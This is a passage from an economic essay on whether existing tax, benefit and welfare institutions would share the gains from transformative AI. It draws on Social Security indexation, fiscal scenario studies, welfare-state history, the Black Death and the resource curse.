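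Value added tax already covers digital services from abroad in many countries. Korinek and Lockwood recommend collecting it on AI services that people buy for their own use and exempting business use. This would raise revenue in any country where people use AI, though again mostly from that country's own residents.

The global minimum tax offers limited help to countries that import AI. Under an agreement that the OECD brokered in 2021, large multinationals are supposed to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a tax haven charges less, other governments can collect the difference. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies, including most of the leading AI developers, from the rules that let foreign governments collect that difference. A country can still top up the tax on profits that an American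 company reports there, but a country that buys AI over the internet usually has no such profits to tax.

That leaves whatever richer countries choose to give. In 2024 the main donor governments spent about $212 billion on aid, or 0.33% of their combined national income. The United Nations target is 0.7%, which most donors have missed for half a century. If AI made the donors ten times richer and they kept giving the same share, aid would come to about $2.1 trillion a year, or a little over $300 for each person in the developing world. That would be a large improvement for someone living on $3 a day, even though the gap between rich and poor countries would have grown enormously.

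*The Missing Institution* proposes an international fund that would hold part of the wealth from AI and pay everyone on Earth a regular dividend, starting with the poorest communities. Its author, Yelizarova, is a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, which works on ways of sharing that wealth. The paper treats the dividend as something closer to a right, on the grounds that AI developers built their systems on public data and knowledge that people accumulated over centuries. The fund's money could come from shares in AI companies, from taxes that governments agree to pass on, or from fees on large firms that automate much of their workforce.

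World GDP is around $115 trillion, so a fund that received 1% of it could pay each person about $140 a year. Collecting the money would be the hard part. Yelizarova discusses an earlier idea, the windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, and concludes that companies could shift or hide profits to stay below it. Shares are harder to hide, but somebody has to buy them or persuade the owners to give them up before they become expensive.

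Yelizarova hopes that a crisis would make governments more willing to agree to a global dividend, as the Depression and the Second World War made them more willing to cooperate before the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But both institutions mainly lend money, and they give more votes to countries that contribute more capital. A global dividend would require the countries with AI companies to give up revenue permanently to people who can't vote in their elections, and nothing in their current tax or aid policy suggests they would.

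## What would today's benefit rules pay out in a much larger economy?

A government that captures only a small share of AI's profits could still collect a lot of money if the economy became large enough. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) base an optimistic forecast on this in *Life after work*. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They expect full automation to make most people much richer, even though it would push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, Social Security (the federal pension and disability programme) could pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year, starting at age 18.

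Social Security costs 5.3% of GDP in 2026, according to the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, or about $1.7 trillion. If GDP grew tenfold and the programme kept the same share, it would have $17 trillion, or about $63,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. That would end poverty as Americans now measure it. But paying each adult $150,000 would take nearly 13% of GDP, so Congress would have to more than double the programme's share.

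The economist Alex Tabarrok's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) makes a more careful estimate of the transfer that would leave workers, as a group, with the income they would have had without AI. It assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of GDP. If AI raises growth to 10%, GDP after ten years is 2.13 times what it would have been, so workers need only 28% of it to stay level. If their share drops to 22.9%, the government has to make up 5.3% of GDP, which is the current cost of Social Security. In a more pessimistic scenario, with growth of 2.1% and a labour share of 56.6%, the transfer is 2.7% of GDP, because such slow growth does little to offset even a small fall in the labour share.

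Tabarrok suggests that the government could provide much of this transfer by replacing payroll taxes, which raise about 6% of GDP, with a tax on consumption. But at a labour share of 22.9%, payroll taxes would raise only about 2.3% of GDP, so abolishing them would cover less than half of the transfer. The target is also modest, because workers would only keep their old income path while their share of the economy fell by more than half.

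Both calculations assume that somebody sets benefits to match the larger economy. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that a universal basic income fixed as a percentage of GDP would become a "universal high income" if GDP grew enormously. Few existing benefits are set as a share of GDP.

### Prices, wages and fund returns

Most governments raise benefits by indexation, which ties payments to a published statistic. A benefit linked to prices keeps its purchasing power. One linked to wages stays the same size relative to workers' pay, and one linked to a fund's returns gives recipients part of what the fund earns.

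Social Security adjusts past earnings for wage growth, then adjusts the pension for inflation. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* page, when someone turns 62, the agency scales up their past earnings by the growth in average wages up to two years before that birthday. The average wage index rose from 21,028 in 1990 to 69,847 in 2024, so a person who turns 62 in 2026 and earned $20,000 in 1990 gets credit for about $66,400. The pension replaces part of these adjusted earnings and, from then on, rises each year with a consumer price index.

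The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024) explains that linking initial pensions to wages keeps them at a stable percentage of earlier earnings from one generation to the next, while linking later increases to prices protects people after they retire. Cogan and Heil, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, calculate that if initial pensions had also been linked to prices, Social Security would now be running yearly surpluses, compared with its actual deficit of $160 billion in 2025.

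On paper, Alaska links its yearly dividend to fund returns. The state has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s, and the statute on FindLaw makes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years available for distribution. Half of that, or a little over half of an average year's income, goes to residents under the text in Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018). The formula excludes gains on shares the fund has not sold, so a boom in AI stocks would not raise the dividend at first.

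Alaska's legislature can also ignore the formula. According to the Juneau Independent, the state abandoned it in 2016, and Alaska's supreme court later ruled that the full payments were not mandatory. For 2026, the governor proposed the formula's dividend of about $3,650 a person. Legislators settled on $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, partly because a larger dividend would have required drawing on state reserves, the newspaper reported.

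### Social Security after a tenfold rise in output

If American output rose tenfold while average wages and the number of pensioners stayed the same, Social Security would still pay out $1.7 trillion a year (all amounts are in 2026 dollars). New pensions follow wages and existing pensions follow prices, so neither would rise. GDP would be about $320 trillion, and the programme's share of it would fall from 5.3% to about 0.5%.

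| Rule | Average wages | Yearly spending | Share of GDP | Average per beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current formula, today's economy | Today's level | $1.7 trillion | 5.3% | $24,000 |
| Current formula, output up tenfold | Unchanged | $1.7 trillion | 0.5% | $24,000 |
| Current formula, output up tenfold | Doubled | $3.4 trillion | 1.1% | $48,000 |
| Fixed share of GDP, output up tenfold | Any level | $17 trillion | 5.3% | $240,000 |

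The result in the third row would take decades to arrive, because people who retired before wages doubled would stay on their old pensions. Even if wages rose tenfold along with output, someone who retired just before the boom would get a tenth of the pension a later retiree received.

The formula has worked well because wages have nearly always grown. The index has fallen only once since 1951, in 2009, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2021) also notes. The index averages only over people who have wages, so it could keep rising while many others lost their jobs. It also counts high earners' wages in full. If Anthropic's employees took $100 billion of their stock pay in a single year, the index and the pensions of everyone reaching 62 two years later would rise by a little under 1%. But a person who lost their job to AI at 40 would have years of zero earnings on their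 record and get a smaller pension, however high the index went.

Even these flat benefits are not guaranteed. A tax on wages supplies 91.3% of Social Security's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). The programme's reserves are on course to run out in 2034, and after that it can pay only what it takes in, about 83% of scheduled benefits at first. In an economy ten times larger, Congress could close today's gap with less than 0.1% of GDP, but if it did nothing, pensions would still fall by about a sixth.

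Norway ties most benefits to a "basic amount" that rises each year with wages, so they too would fall far behind GDP if wages stayed flat. Norway might still rank above the United States, since its benefits start higher, but people in both countries would get a much smaller share of GDP through benefits than today's figures suggest. Italy comes closer to sharing growth automatically because it credits workers' pension accounts with the growth rate of GDP, although contributions depend on wages, and pensions rise with prices after retirement.

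### The American budget under four AI scenarios

Benefits would fall behind GDP under much milder growth too. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI would affect the federal budget over 30 years if Congress left policy unchanged. It starts from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. The CBO also expects total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, to grow by 1.1% a year in most of the private economy. Dynan and colleagues added more AI-driven growth in four scenarios, without saying how likely each one is.

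| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 16% higher | 39 points lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labour force participation down 1 | Top fifth | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
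| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, labour force participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 35% higher | 49 points lower |

Debt still rises in all four scenarios, to between about 126% and 136% of GDP. In the first scenario, only 2 of the 39 points of improvement come from extra tax revenue, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, the same lag that shrank Social Security in the example above. Existing pensions follow prices, and fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, as incomes rise. Spending that Congress votes on each year, from defence to research, falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

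Debt falls further when the richest fifth gets all the extra income, because that group pays an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. The third scenario has the same GDP and the same debt estimate, but the estimate leaves out the cost of supporting people without jobs. In the fourth, growth is twice as fast but debt is no lower, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of only 15% on the extra capital income. They use a rate of 10% for ordinary returns on new investment and 28% for existing assets and exceptional profits, average the two, and lower the result to account for evasion. If high-paid workers shared in the gains, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49.

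In the fourth scenario, people who keep their jobs gain only somewhat better public services, and people who lose their jobs are probably poorer. But even this scenario is far milder than transformative AI, since it makes the economy only about a third larger after 30 years.

Dynan and colleagues list possible responses without ranking them. In any of the scenarios, Congress could raise spending and cut taxes to keep both near their usual share of GDP. To counter inequality, it could expand housing aid and health subsidies or offer everyone free services such as preschool. If jobs disappeared for good, it could make workers about 15% cheaper to hire by abolishing payroll taxes, create public jobs in child care and elder care, or encourage earlier retirement. They also consider higher taxes on capital and two forms of public ownership, a sovereign wealth fund and personal accounts holding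 shares.

The remaining option, a basic income of $15,000 a person, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is about 16% of GDP, and almost as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. If output were ten times larger, the same payment would cost about 1.6% of GDP. A rich enough country could easily afford a programme that looks unaffordable today, but legislators would still have to pass a law to create it.

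Congress could also pass some laws in advance. Dynan and colleagues suggest automatic triggers, such as a rule that the government starts buying shares once capital's share of national income passes a set level. Such a rule would respond to income shifting from wages to capital, which wage indexation misses. Legislators might find it easier to agree on before anyone knows who will gain, and waiting for clear evidence could give the new owners time to entrench themselves.

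### Benefits designed for short spells without work

Unemployment insurance has a different weakness, a time limit. Dynan and colleagues report that a laid-off worker in the United States generally receives about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Norway pays about 62% of former earnings, also up to a cap, and most people who had a steady job can claim for two years.

If a worker on $60,000 loses their job to AI and never finds another, American unemployment insurance pays $15,000 in total and Norwegian insurance about $75,000, ignoring the caps. Over ten years, that replaces 2.5% of the lost wages in the United States and 12.5% in Norway. After two years, the Norwegian can apply for means-tested assistance from the municipality. An American without children could be limited to three months of food aid in three years unless they work or train at least 20 hours a week.

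Governments limit benefits partly to keep people looking for work. Dynan and colleagues cite research which found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits get closer to running out. This is a good reason for a limit when there are jobs to find, but a weaker one as jobs become scarce. Dynan and colleagues also cite research that supports higher benefits when jobs are scarce.

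Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, also depends on another job being available. An American scheme for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages, for up to two years, to those aged 50 and over. Its authorization has lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim.

### Whether legislatures would keep up

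Legislatures often improve benefit rules. Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue because public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today. The American record partly supports this view. Dynan and colleagues find that spending on benefits other than Social Security and the major health programmes has shown no trend as a share of GDP for six decades. Congress has therefore let these programmes grow about as fast as the economy, and it could do so again.

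Some benefits have fallen far behind, though. In 1996 Congress replaced the main programme of cash aid for poor families with a fixed federal grant of about $16.5 billion a year. It has never indexed the grant, and inflation has removed about half of its value. Much of the growth in other social spending reflects an ageing population. The trustees expect Social Security's cost to reach 6.9% of GDP in 2084, mainly because there will be more pensioners for each worker, so spending can rise as a share of GDP without anyone's benefit becoming more generous.

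Keeping benefits in step with the economy was also easier in the past. Wages grew roughly in line with GDP over the long run, so formulas tied to wages raised new pensions at about the same rate without a vote. Both the continuity view and the break view predict that record, and it is weak evidence about a period when wages and output diverge. Legislatures also had more time to change the rules, which can take years. Alaska's legislators have been arguing over their dividend formula for roughly nine years. Output takes about 116 years to rise tenfold at 2% growth, but would take about nine at 30%.

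### What the money could buy

A larger cash benefit may buy less than it seems to, because AI can't increase the supply of everything people want. Robots could build more flats but could not make more land in central Oslo or San Francisco. If most goods became cheap, people would have more to spend on whatever stayed scarce and would bid up its price.

Price indexation protects people against rising prices only on average. Suppose the typical household spends a third of its budget on rent, rents double and all other prices halve. These changes cancel out in the price index, so benefits do not rise. But the cost of living rises by 25% for a pensioner who spends half their income on rent, while it halves for one who owns their home outright.

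How much medicine, software or food people can buy depends on how much money they have and how cheaply machines can produce the goods. Whether they can buy a flat near the sea also depends on how much money everyone else has. If a pensioner's income doubles while the owners of AI companies become twenty times richer, the pensioner can afford far better health care but may still have to move inland because richer buyers outbid them. A benefit fixed as a share of GDP would offer more protection, since it would rise with the incomes of the other bidders.

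## How long do redistribution institutions last, and what has broken them?

In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government stopped raising Britain's basic state pension in line with wages and linked it to prices instead. Over the next 25 years the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth, but no government tried to abolish it.

Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan both wanted a smaller state, but neither cut social spending much. Between 1980 and 1990 it went from 15.6% to 14.9% of GDP in Britain and from 12.8% to 13.2% in the United States, according to the economic historian Peter Lindert in *Social spending and the welfare state*. His figures, which exclude education, show much larger changes in earlier decades. Swedish social spending rose from 1% of GDP in 1910 to almost 25% in 1980, and American spending grew elevenfold in the 1930s.

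### Why programmes are hard to undo

The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), explains path dependence with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first few draws are luck, but they change the odds of every later draw. If 7 of the first 10 balls are red, there is a 95% chance that the final share of red will be between 40% and 93%. If 700 of the first 1,000 are red, that range narrows to between 67% and 73%.

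Government programmes gather support in a similar way, starting with the people they pay. In an earlier book on Reagan and Thatcher, *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson argued that cuts impose large losses on people who notice them and bring small savings to taxpayers who mostly don't. A pensioner who loses £1,000 a year is more likely to remember it at the next election than a taxpayer who saves £20.

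Programmes also create administrative systems that remain useful. A country that taxes wages needs a register of employers, a reporting system and trained staff, and once it has them, collecting one more percentage point costs very little. Pierson dislikes the common practice of calling such investments sunk costs, because economists use that term for past spending that should not affect today's choices. A working tax register should affect them, because it makes the existing system cheaper to keep every year.

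Institutions can also last because people plan around them. American employers began offering health insurance to attract workers during the Second World War, when wage controls stopped them from offering higher pay. According to Lindert (2006), in *What Has Happened to the Inefficient Welfare State?*, tax law and court rulings had made the link between jobs and insurance permanent by 1954. The wage controls ended soon after the war, but by then families, unions and insurers had planned around the arrangement, and most working-age Americans still get their insurance this way.

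Pierson thinks these effects are stronger in politics than in business, partly because a badly run pension system has no rival to lose customers to, as a firm would. Politicians rarely look far beyond the next election, and most constitutions make it harder to change a law than to leave it alone. People who hold power can also rewrite the rules to keep it. This could help redistribution last, but it could just as easily work against redistribution if the owners of AI companies wrote the rules.

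The theory explains why something persists better than it identifies what will persist. Public support for the elderly, for example, has lasted much better than any particular way of providing it. Germany's public pensions of the 1880s and America's of 1935 both began as schemes meant to save up contributions, and both drifted into paying today's pensioners from today's wages. Thatcher pushed Britain towards private accounts, and later governments moved part of the way back. Lindert concludes that democracies abandon funded pensions at least as easily as they adopt them.

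Benefits can also fall behind incomes while total spending keeps its share of GDP. Lindert estimates that pensions per elderly person fell by 18% relative to GDP per head in the 1980s and 1990s, other things equal, because populations aged while transfers hardly rose as a share of GDP. Few pensioners protested, because growth kept their pensions from falling in absolute terms. Social Security's share of GDP would likewise shrink with little protest if output rose tenfold and wages did not.

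### Did past rankings predict later ones?

A rank correlation measures how well countries keep their order. It is 1 if the order stays the same, around 0 if the old order is no guide to the new one, and −1 if the order reverses. The usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's old and new rank. Fishback (2022), in *Safety Nets and Social Welfare Expenditures in World Economic History*, lists public social spending as a share of GDP for 19 countries in 1930, 1980 and 2017. For 1930 and 1980 the squared differences add up to 652, which gives a correlation of 0.43. The rows below that start in 1960 use figures from Lindert (1996), in *What Limits Social Spending?*, with Fishback's for 2017. They cover Greece and Switzerland in place of Spain and Portugal.

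| First year | Later year | Years between | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1980 | 50 | 0.43 |
| 1930 | 2017 | 87 | 0.05 |
| 1960 | 1980 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 1960 | 2017 | 57 | 0.57 |
| 1980 | 2017 | 37 | 0.51 |

Countries' ranking by social spending in 1930 predicted their ranking in 1980 moderately well, but predicted the 2017 ranking no better than chance. Between 1930 and 2017, Ireland fell from second place to last, while France rose from twelfth to first and Italy from near the bottom to fifth. Most of these countries spent less than 3% of GDP in 1930, so small differences decided their rank. The 1960 ranking, after most of them had built the main parts of a welfare state, predicted later rankings much better. The top and bottom have changed little since 2017. In 2024 Austria, Finland and France spent the most, at just over 30% of GDP, and Ireland still spent 15% or less, according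 to the OECD.

These correlations are less precise than they look. With 19 countries, the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about zero to 0.74. Among the 12 countries in continental Europe, the correlation between 1960 and 2017 drops to 0.39, and among the other seven (the English-speaking countries and Japan) it is roughly zero, so the 1960 ranking mainly predicted that continental Europe would keep spending more than the rest.

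Some of the movement reflects accounting. Dutch public social spending fell from 23.0% of GDP in 1980 to 16.6% in 2017, while compulsory private social spending rose from 0.4% to 6.6%, largely because the government moved health insurance to regulated private insurers. Without the Netherlands, the correlation between countries' spending levels in 1980 and 2017 is 0.70. Ireland's figure is low partly because the profits that foreign companies book there inflate its GDP.

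The older numbers are rough too. Lindert's more recent estimate for Spain in 1930 is nine times the one in Fishback's table, though using it only lowers the first correlation to 0.41. Our World in Data's *Public social expenditure as a share of GDP* (2025) combines two OECD series that give different figures for the same years. It joins them by assuming that both followed the same trend.

Much social spending depends on the age of the population, so a stable ranking does not prove that countries have a stable willingness to share. Across 133 countries, Fishback finds that the ratio of old people to working-age people predicts social spending far better than anything else he tested. A typical difference in ageing is associated with about four times as much extra spending as a typical difference in citizens' political voice. Japan rose from last of the 19 countries in 1960 to eleventh in 2017,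 while its population became one of the oldest in the world.

Social spending grew in the twentieth century mostly through insurance that workers and employers paid for with taxes on wages. Fishback reports that aid to the poor that does not depend on contributions, excluding health care, is still less than 2 or 3% of GDP. He argues that contributions removed the stigma of receiving benefits, because people felt they had paid for them. Lindert notes that workers in the big welfare states largely fund their own safety net.

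The record since 1960 mostly covers wage-funded insurance in countries where most adults earn wages. Both the continuity view and the break view predict that such insurance will last in those countries. No large country has yet used taxes on capital to pay people who never contributed, on the scale that full automation would require.

### Tastes that outlive the system that formed them

Institutions might also last because people come to approve of them. Germany allows an unusual test of this because it was split between two economic systems for four decades and then reunited. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked Germans whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who were old, sick or out of work. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after the economists adjusted for income and other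 personal circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism, and it was shrinking at a rate that would close it in one to two generations.

Later research by Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the future East already had more industrial workers and more communist voters before the war, and that about a fifth of its people left before the Berlin Wall went up. Some of the difference in attitudes may therefore predate communist rule or reflect differences between those who left and those who stayed.

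Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal (2011) studied immigrants in Europe, who live under one country's institutions after growing up under another's. Immigrants from countries where people strongly favour redistribution favoured it more themselves, and this effect was about as large as the effect of their household income. It was weaker among more assimilated immigrants but still present in immigrants' children.

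If attitudes take one or two generations to change and AI transforms the economy within a decade, voters in Norway and the United States would enter that period with nearly the attitudes they have now. This supports the continuity view, but attitudes alone do not keep institutions in place. In 1990, West German law, money and social insurance replaced most of East Germany's old system, even though East Germans still preferred a larger role for the state years later.

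Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) examines the broader literature on whether events from centuries ago still shape how people live, and argues that many of these studies greatly overstate their certainty. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Kelly took more than two dozen well-known studies and replaced the historical cause with random patterns that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, these random patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

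The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, who has written several such studies, defended the field in a 2021 survey. The best reply to Kelly is that many of these studies do more than compare maps. Some compare villages just either side of a former border, where random regional patterns are less likely to distort the results, and others have evidence of how past influences were passed on. A wider margin of error also doesn't show that there is no effect.

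Luttmer and Singhal's method avoids part of Kelly's problem, because people from one birthplace live in many different countries. But birth countries still form regional clusters, and a survey comparing East and West Germany covers only two cases, however many people answer it. The rank correlations for social spending have the same weakness, as their drop within continental Europe shows.

### Sweden before equality

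Institutions and tastes can change quickly. Sweden became a byword for equality, but around 1900 the richest tenth of Swedes owned roughly nine-tenths of private wealth, and most men could not vote for parliament. In local elections, a person's number of votes rose with taxable income and property, and companies could vote too. In the early 1870s, several dozen rural districts each had a single voter who held a majority of the votes. Local councils helped choose the upper house of parliament, so wealth also carried extra weight there.

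Erik Bengtsson argues in *The Swedish Sonderweg in Question* (2019) that Sweden became equal late, through the labour movement and other mass organisations that fought an unusually undemocratic system. Many historians had instead traced Swedish equality to centuries of independent peasant farming. Parliament gave most men the vote in 1909, and in 1918, with revolution spreading in neighbouring countries, it agreed to equal votes for men and women. (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have built a formal model in which elites share power because they fear revolt.) The Social Democrats then led nearly every government from 1932 to 1976.

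Sweden's reversal would have surprised a forecaster in 1900 who ranked countries by wealth inequality or voting rights, since either measure placed Sweden among the least promising candidates in western Europe. It would have been less surprising to one who looked at public social spending. In Fishback's figures, Sweden already ranked fifth of 19 countries in 1900, at 0.9% of GDP, with Denmark and Norway in the top two places. Swedish parishes had long organised poor relief, and the country had capable local administration. The reversal was real, but some of the institutions it relied on existed before the electorate that expanded them.

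Sweden has since cut some benefits but kept its welfare state. It raised some benefits to nearly 100% of lost earnings in the 1970s, then cut them to around 80% in the 1990s after running into serious budget problems. In 2010 it still spent 26% of GDP on social programmes.

Changes in who holds power have also led to cuts in support. Poor relief in England and Wales helped bring British social spending to 2.7% of GDP in 1820, the highest figure Lindert found anywhere at that date. Spending had already fallen to 2.0% by 1830. In 1832 Parliament extended the vote to more of the propertied middle class, who paid for relief, but not to the labourers who received it. In 1834 it made relief much harsher, which helped reduce social spending to 1.1% of GDP by 1840.

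### War, depression and taxes on the rich

The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), studied such changes in 20 countries over two centuries and found that the steepest taxes on the rich followed wars fought by mass armies. Countries that mobilised for the First World War raised their top rates far more than countries that stayed out. Giving everyone the vote had little effect on these rates by itself.

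Scheve and Stasavage explain this as a matter of fairness. Governments were forcing ordinary men to risk their lives while some owners of capital earned more from the war, so politicians could present a heavy tax on the rich as compensation. British campaigners called such a tax the "conscription of wealth". Political speeches of the time emphasized equal sacrifice, which supports this explanation over the simpler one that governments at war need money and take it from whoever has it. Governments could also have raised the money from everyone, as they often did in earlier wars.

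The new taxes did not all last. America's top rate was back to 25% by 1925. It rose again in the Depression, reached 94% in 1944 and stayed above 60% until 1981, then fell to 28% by 1988. One large shock, the first world war, produced high rates that lasted about seven years, while the Depression and the second world war together produced high rates that lasted half a century. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that the fairness argument will return in that form, since modern armies rely more on technology than on mass conscription.

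The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, had a similar effect on spending. American social spending rose from 0.56% of GDP in 1930 to 6.2% in 1940. The United States moved from eighth to first among the ten countries for which Lindert has figures in both years. The 1940 figures are approximate, and some of these countries were at war, but the change is too large to be an artefact.

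By 1950 the United States was seventh among the same ten countries. Its spending had hardly fallen, but Britain and France had expanded theirs to about 11% of GDP. Social Security, which the New Deal created, survived and still dominates American social policy. But a forecaster in 1940 who expected the newest and largest programme to keep America ahead would have been wrong within ten years.

Neither war nor depression was strictly necessary for these expansions. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars and still built one of the largest welfare states, although it kept many men in military service during the second. In all these expansions, governments depended on large numbers of people as voters, workers or soldiers. Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004) explains the rise in social transfers mainly by the spread of democracy, but also by ageing, rising incomes, globalisation and how closely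 middle-income voters identified with the poor. AI could leave people their votes while removing much of their importance as workers and soldiers, and none of the twentieth-century cases shows what would happen then.

### The Black Death and AI

A critical juncture is a shock large enough to put a country's institutions on a new course. Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known example, from *Why Nations Fail* (2012), is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50% of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Nagar and Eaves (2026) retell it in their essay on AI, *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* Labour became scarce everywhere, and wages rose. In eastern Europe, lords used their power to hold pay down, and serfdom grew stronger, while in western Europe workers' position improved and feudalism weakened.

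Western lords tried to stop this. The English Parliament capped wages by law in 1351, but employers who needed workers paid more anyway, and thirty years later the peasants revolted. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the different outcomes in east and west to conditions that looked only slightly different before the plague. Eastern lords were a little better organised and held larger estates. Eastern towns were also smaller and weaker, and towns were where a runaway peasant might find work.

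The story is plausible, but the evidence is less clear. Serfdom east of the Elbe hardened mainly in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, well after the plague, and landlords there had a new reason to tie down labour because they could sell grain to the growing cities of the west. The Black Death may have opened the gap between east and west, but other events widened it. With only one plague and two broad regions to compare, it is hard to separate the plague's effect from the effects of those other events.

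Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make institutions diverge for several reasons. AI affects many industries in different ways and develops faster than legislation. Access to it is very unequal, with more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and China. Governments also disagree more about what AI is than they did about what Covid was. In general, Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge more the faster AI advances and the more it stays concentrated in a few places.

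Old rules can also determine the outcome of new cases by default. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed fake sexual images when victims reported them as copyright violations but left them up when victims reported a breach of privacy, because a strong law existed only for copyright. Nobody had chosen that as a policy on deepfakes. Similarly, tax rules for 1990s software companies could determine who owns the gains from AI because nobody replaced them in time.

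Most of Nagar and Eaves's other examples are new government bodies and posts for AI itself, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Emirati minister for AI. These show governments reacting differently to the technology, but they are not evidence that taxes and benefits will diverge, because a country could easily have an excellent AI institute and redistribute very little.

The plague also had the opposite effect on labour from the one many economists expect of AI. It made workers scarce, which strengthened their position even where the law was against them. If AI makes labour abundant, workers everywhere would lack the main advantage that western workers had in the fourteenth century.

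The idea of a critical juncture seems to support both sides of the argument about prediction. If small differences grow into large ones, present conditions should matter more than usual, but small differences are hard to measure, and the ones that grow may not be the ones people rank. In 1346 peasants in eastern and western Europe owed their lords broadly similar duties, so comparing those duties would have been little help in predicting the next three centuries. The strength of the towns would have been a better clue. For AI, the equivalent might be a state's existing shareholdings or its ability to tax gains that owners have not cashed in, rather than the size of its welfare budget.

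Suppose Pierson's urn holds 700 red balls and 300 black ones, and a shock removes all but seven red and three black. Red still has a 91% chance of finishing with the majority. But its final share, which was almost certain to be near 70%, could now be anywhere from 40% to 93%, depending largely on the next few draws. Similarly, a country that shares more than others today could remain likely to do so after a shock, even though nobody could say how much its public would get.

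That 91% holds only if the old drawing rule still applies. If the break view is right, AI would change that rule by ending the need for workers, and a long lead would matter much less. Oil has already given some governments large revenues that didn't depend on their people's work.

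## Did institutions predict who gained from oil and mineral windfalls?

Oil money is a windfall, a large unplanned gain in income, and it usually goes first to whoever controls the state. The continuity view implies that well-governed countries shared this money widely and badly governed ones did not. The break view implies that oil weakened institutions nearly everywhere.

Economists first studied how resource wealth affects growth. In the 1990s Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported that countries which relied on exporting raw materials in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, reran the analysis and got the same result. Earning an extra 10 percentage points of national income from such exports was associated with growth about 0.9 percentage points a year slower. Findings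 like this made the "resource curse" famous, the claim that resource wealth can leave a country poorer, less equal or less democratic than it would otherwise be.

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, split 42 countries whose raw-material exports exceeded 10% of GDP into two halves by the quality of their institutions. Among the countries with worse institutions, those with more resources grew much more slowly, while resources and growth were practically unrelated among the countries with better institutions.

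### Producers and grabbers

Mehlum and colleagues explain the difference by what entrepreneurs do for a living. In their model, an entrepreneur can run a business or try to grab the rents from natural resources, for example through bribery or political connections. Producers get some of the rents too. The quality of institutions, λ, is a producer's share of the rents divided by a grabber's share. At λ = 0 the grabbers take everything, and at λ = 1 there is no advantage in being one. All entrepreneurs stay in business as long as

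λ ≥ R ÷ (R + N × π)

where R is the total rent, N is the number of entrepreneurs, and π is the profit each makes from production when all of them produce.

Suppose 100 entrepreneurs can each make $1 million in business, and λ is 0.3. If the rents are $25 million, the required λ is 0.2, so the country's institutions are good enough. Each producer makes $1.25 million, while one who switched to grabbing would get only about $830,000. If the rents rise to $80 million, the required λ rises to 0.44, and the same institutions are no longer good enough. Producers would now make $1.8 million each, but the first to switch would get $2.67 million, so some of them leave their businesses.

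If business profits stayed at $1 million, each extra dollar of rent above about $43 million would attract just enough new grabbers to cancel the gain. In the full model, each firm that closes also leaves the others with fewer customers, so the loss exceeds the gain and the extra oil rent makes the country poorer. A forecaster who has seen a country manage a modest windfall should therefore be less confident that it will manage one many times larger.

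The model is about national income and has little to do with how that income is shared. In it, workers earn the same wage whether entrepreneurs produce or grab, so even perfect institutions make only the entrepreneurs richer.

### Institutions and growth in 87 countries

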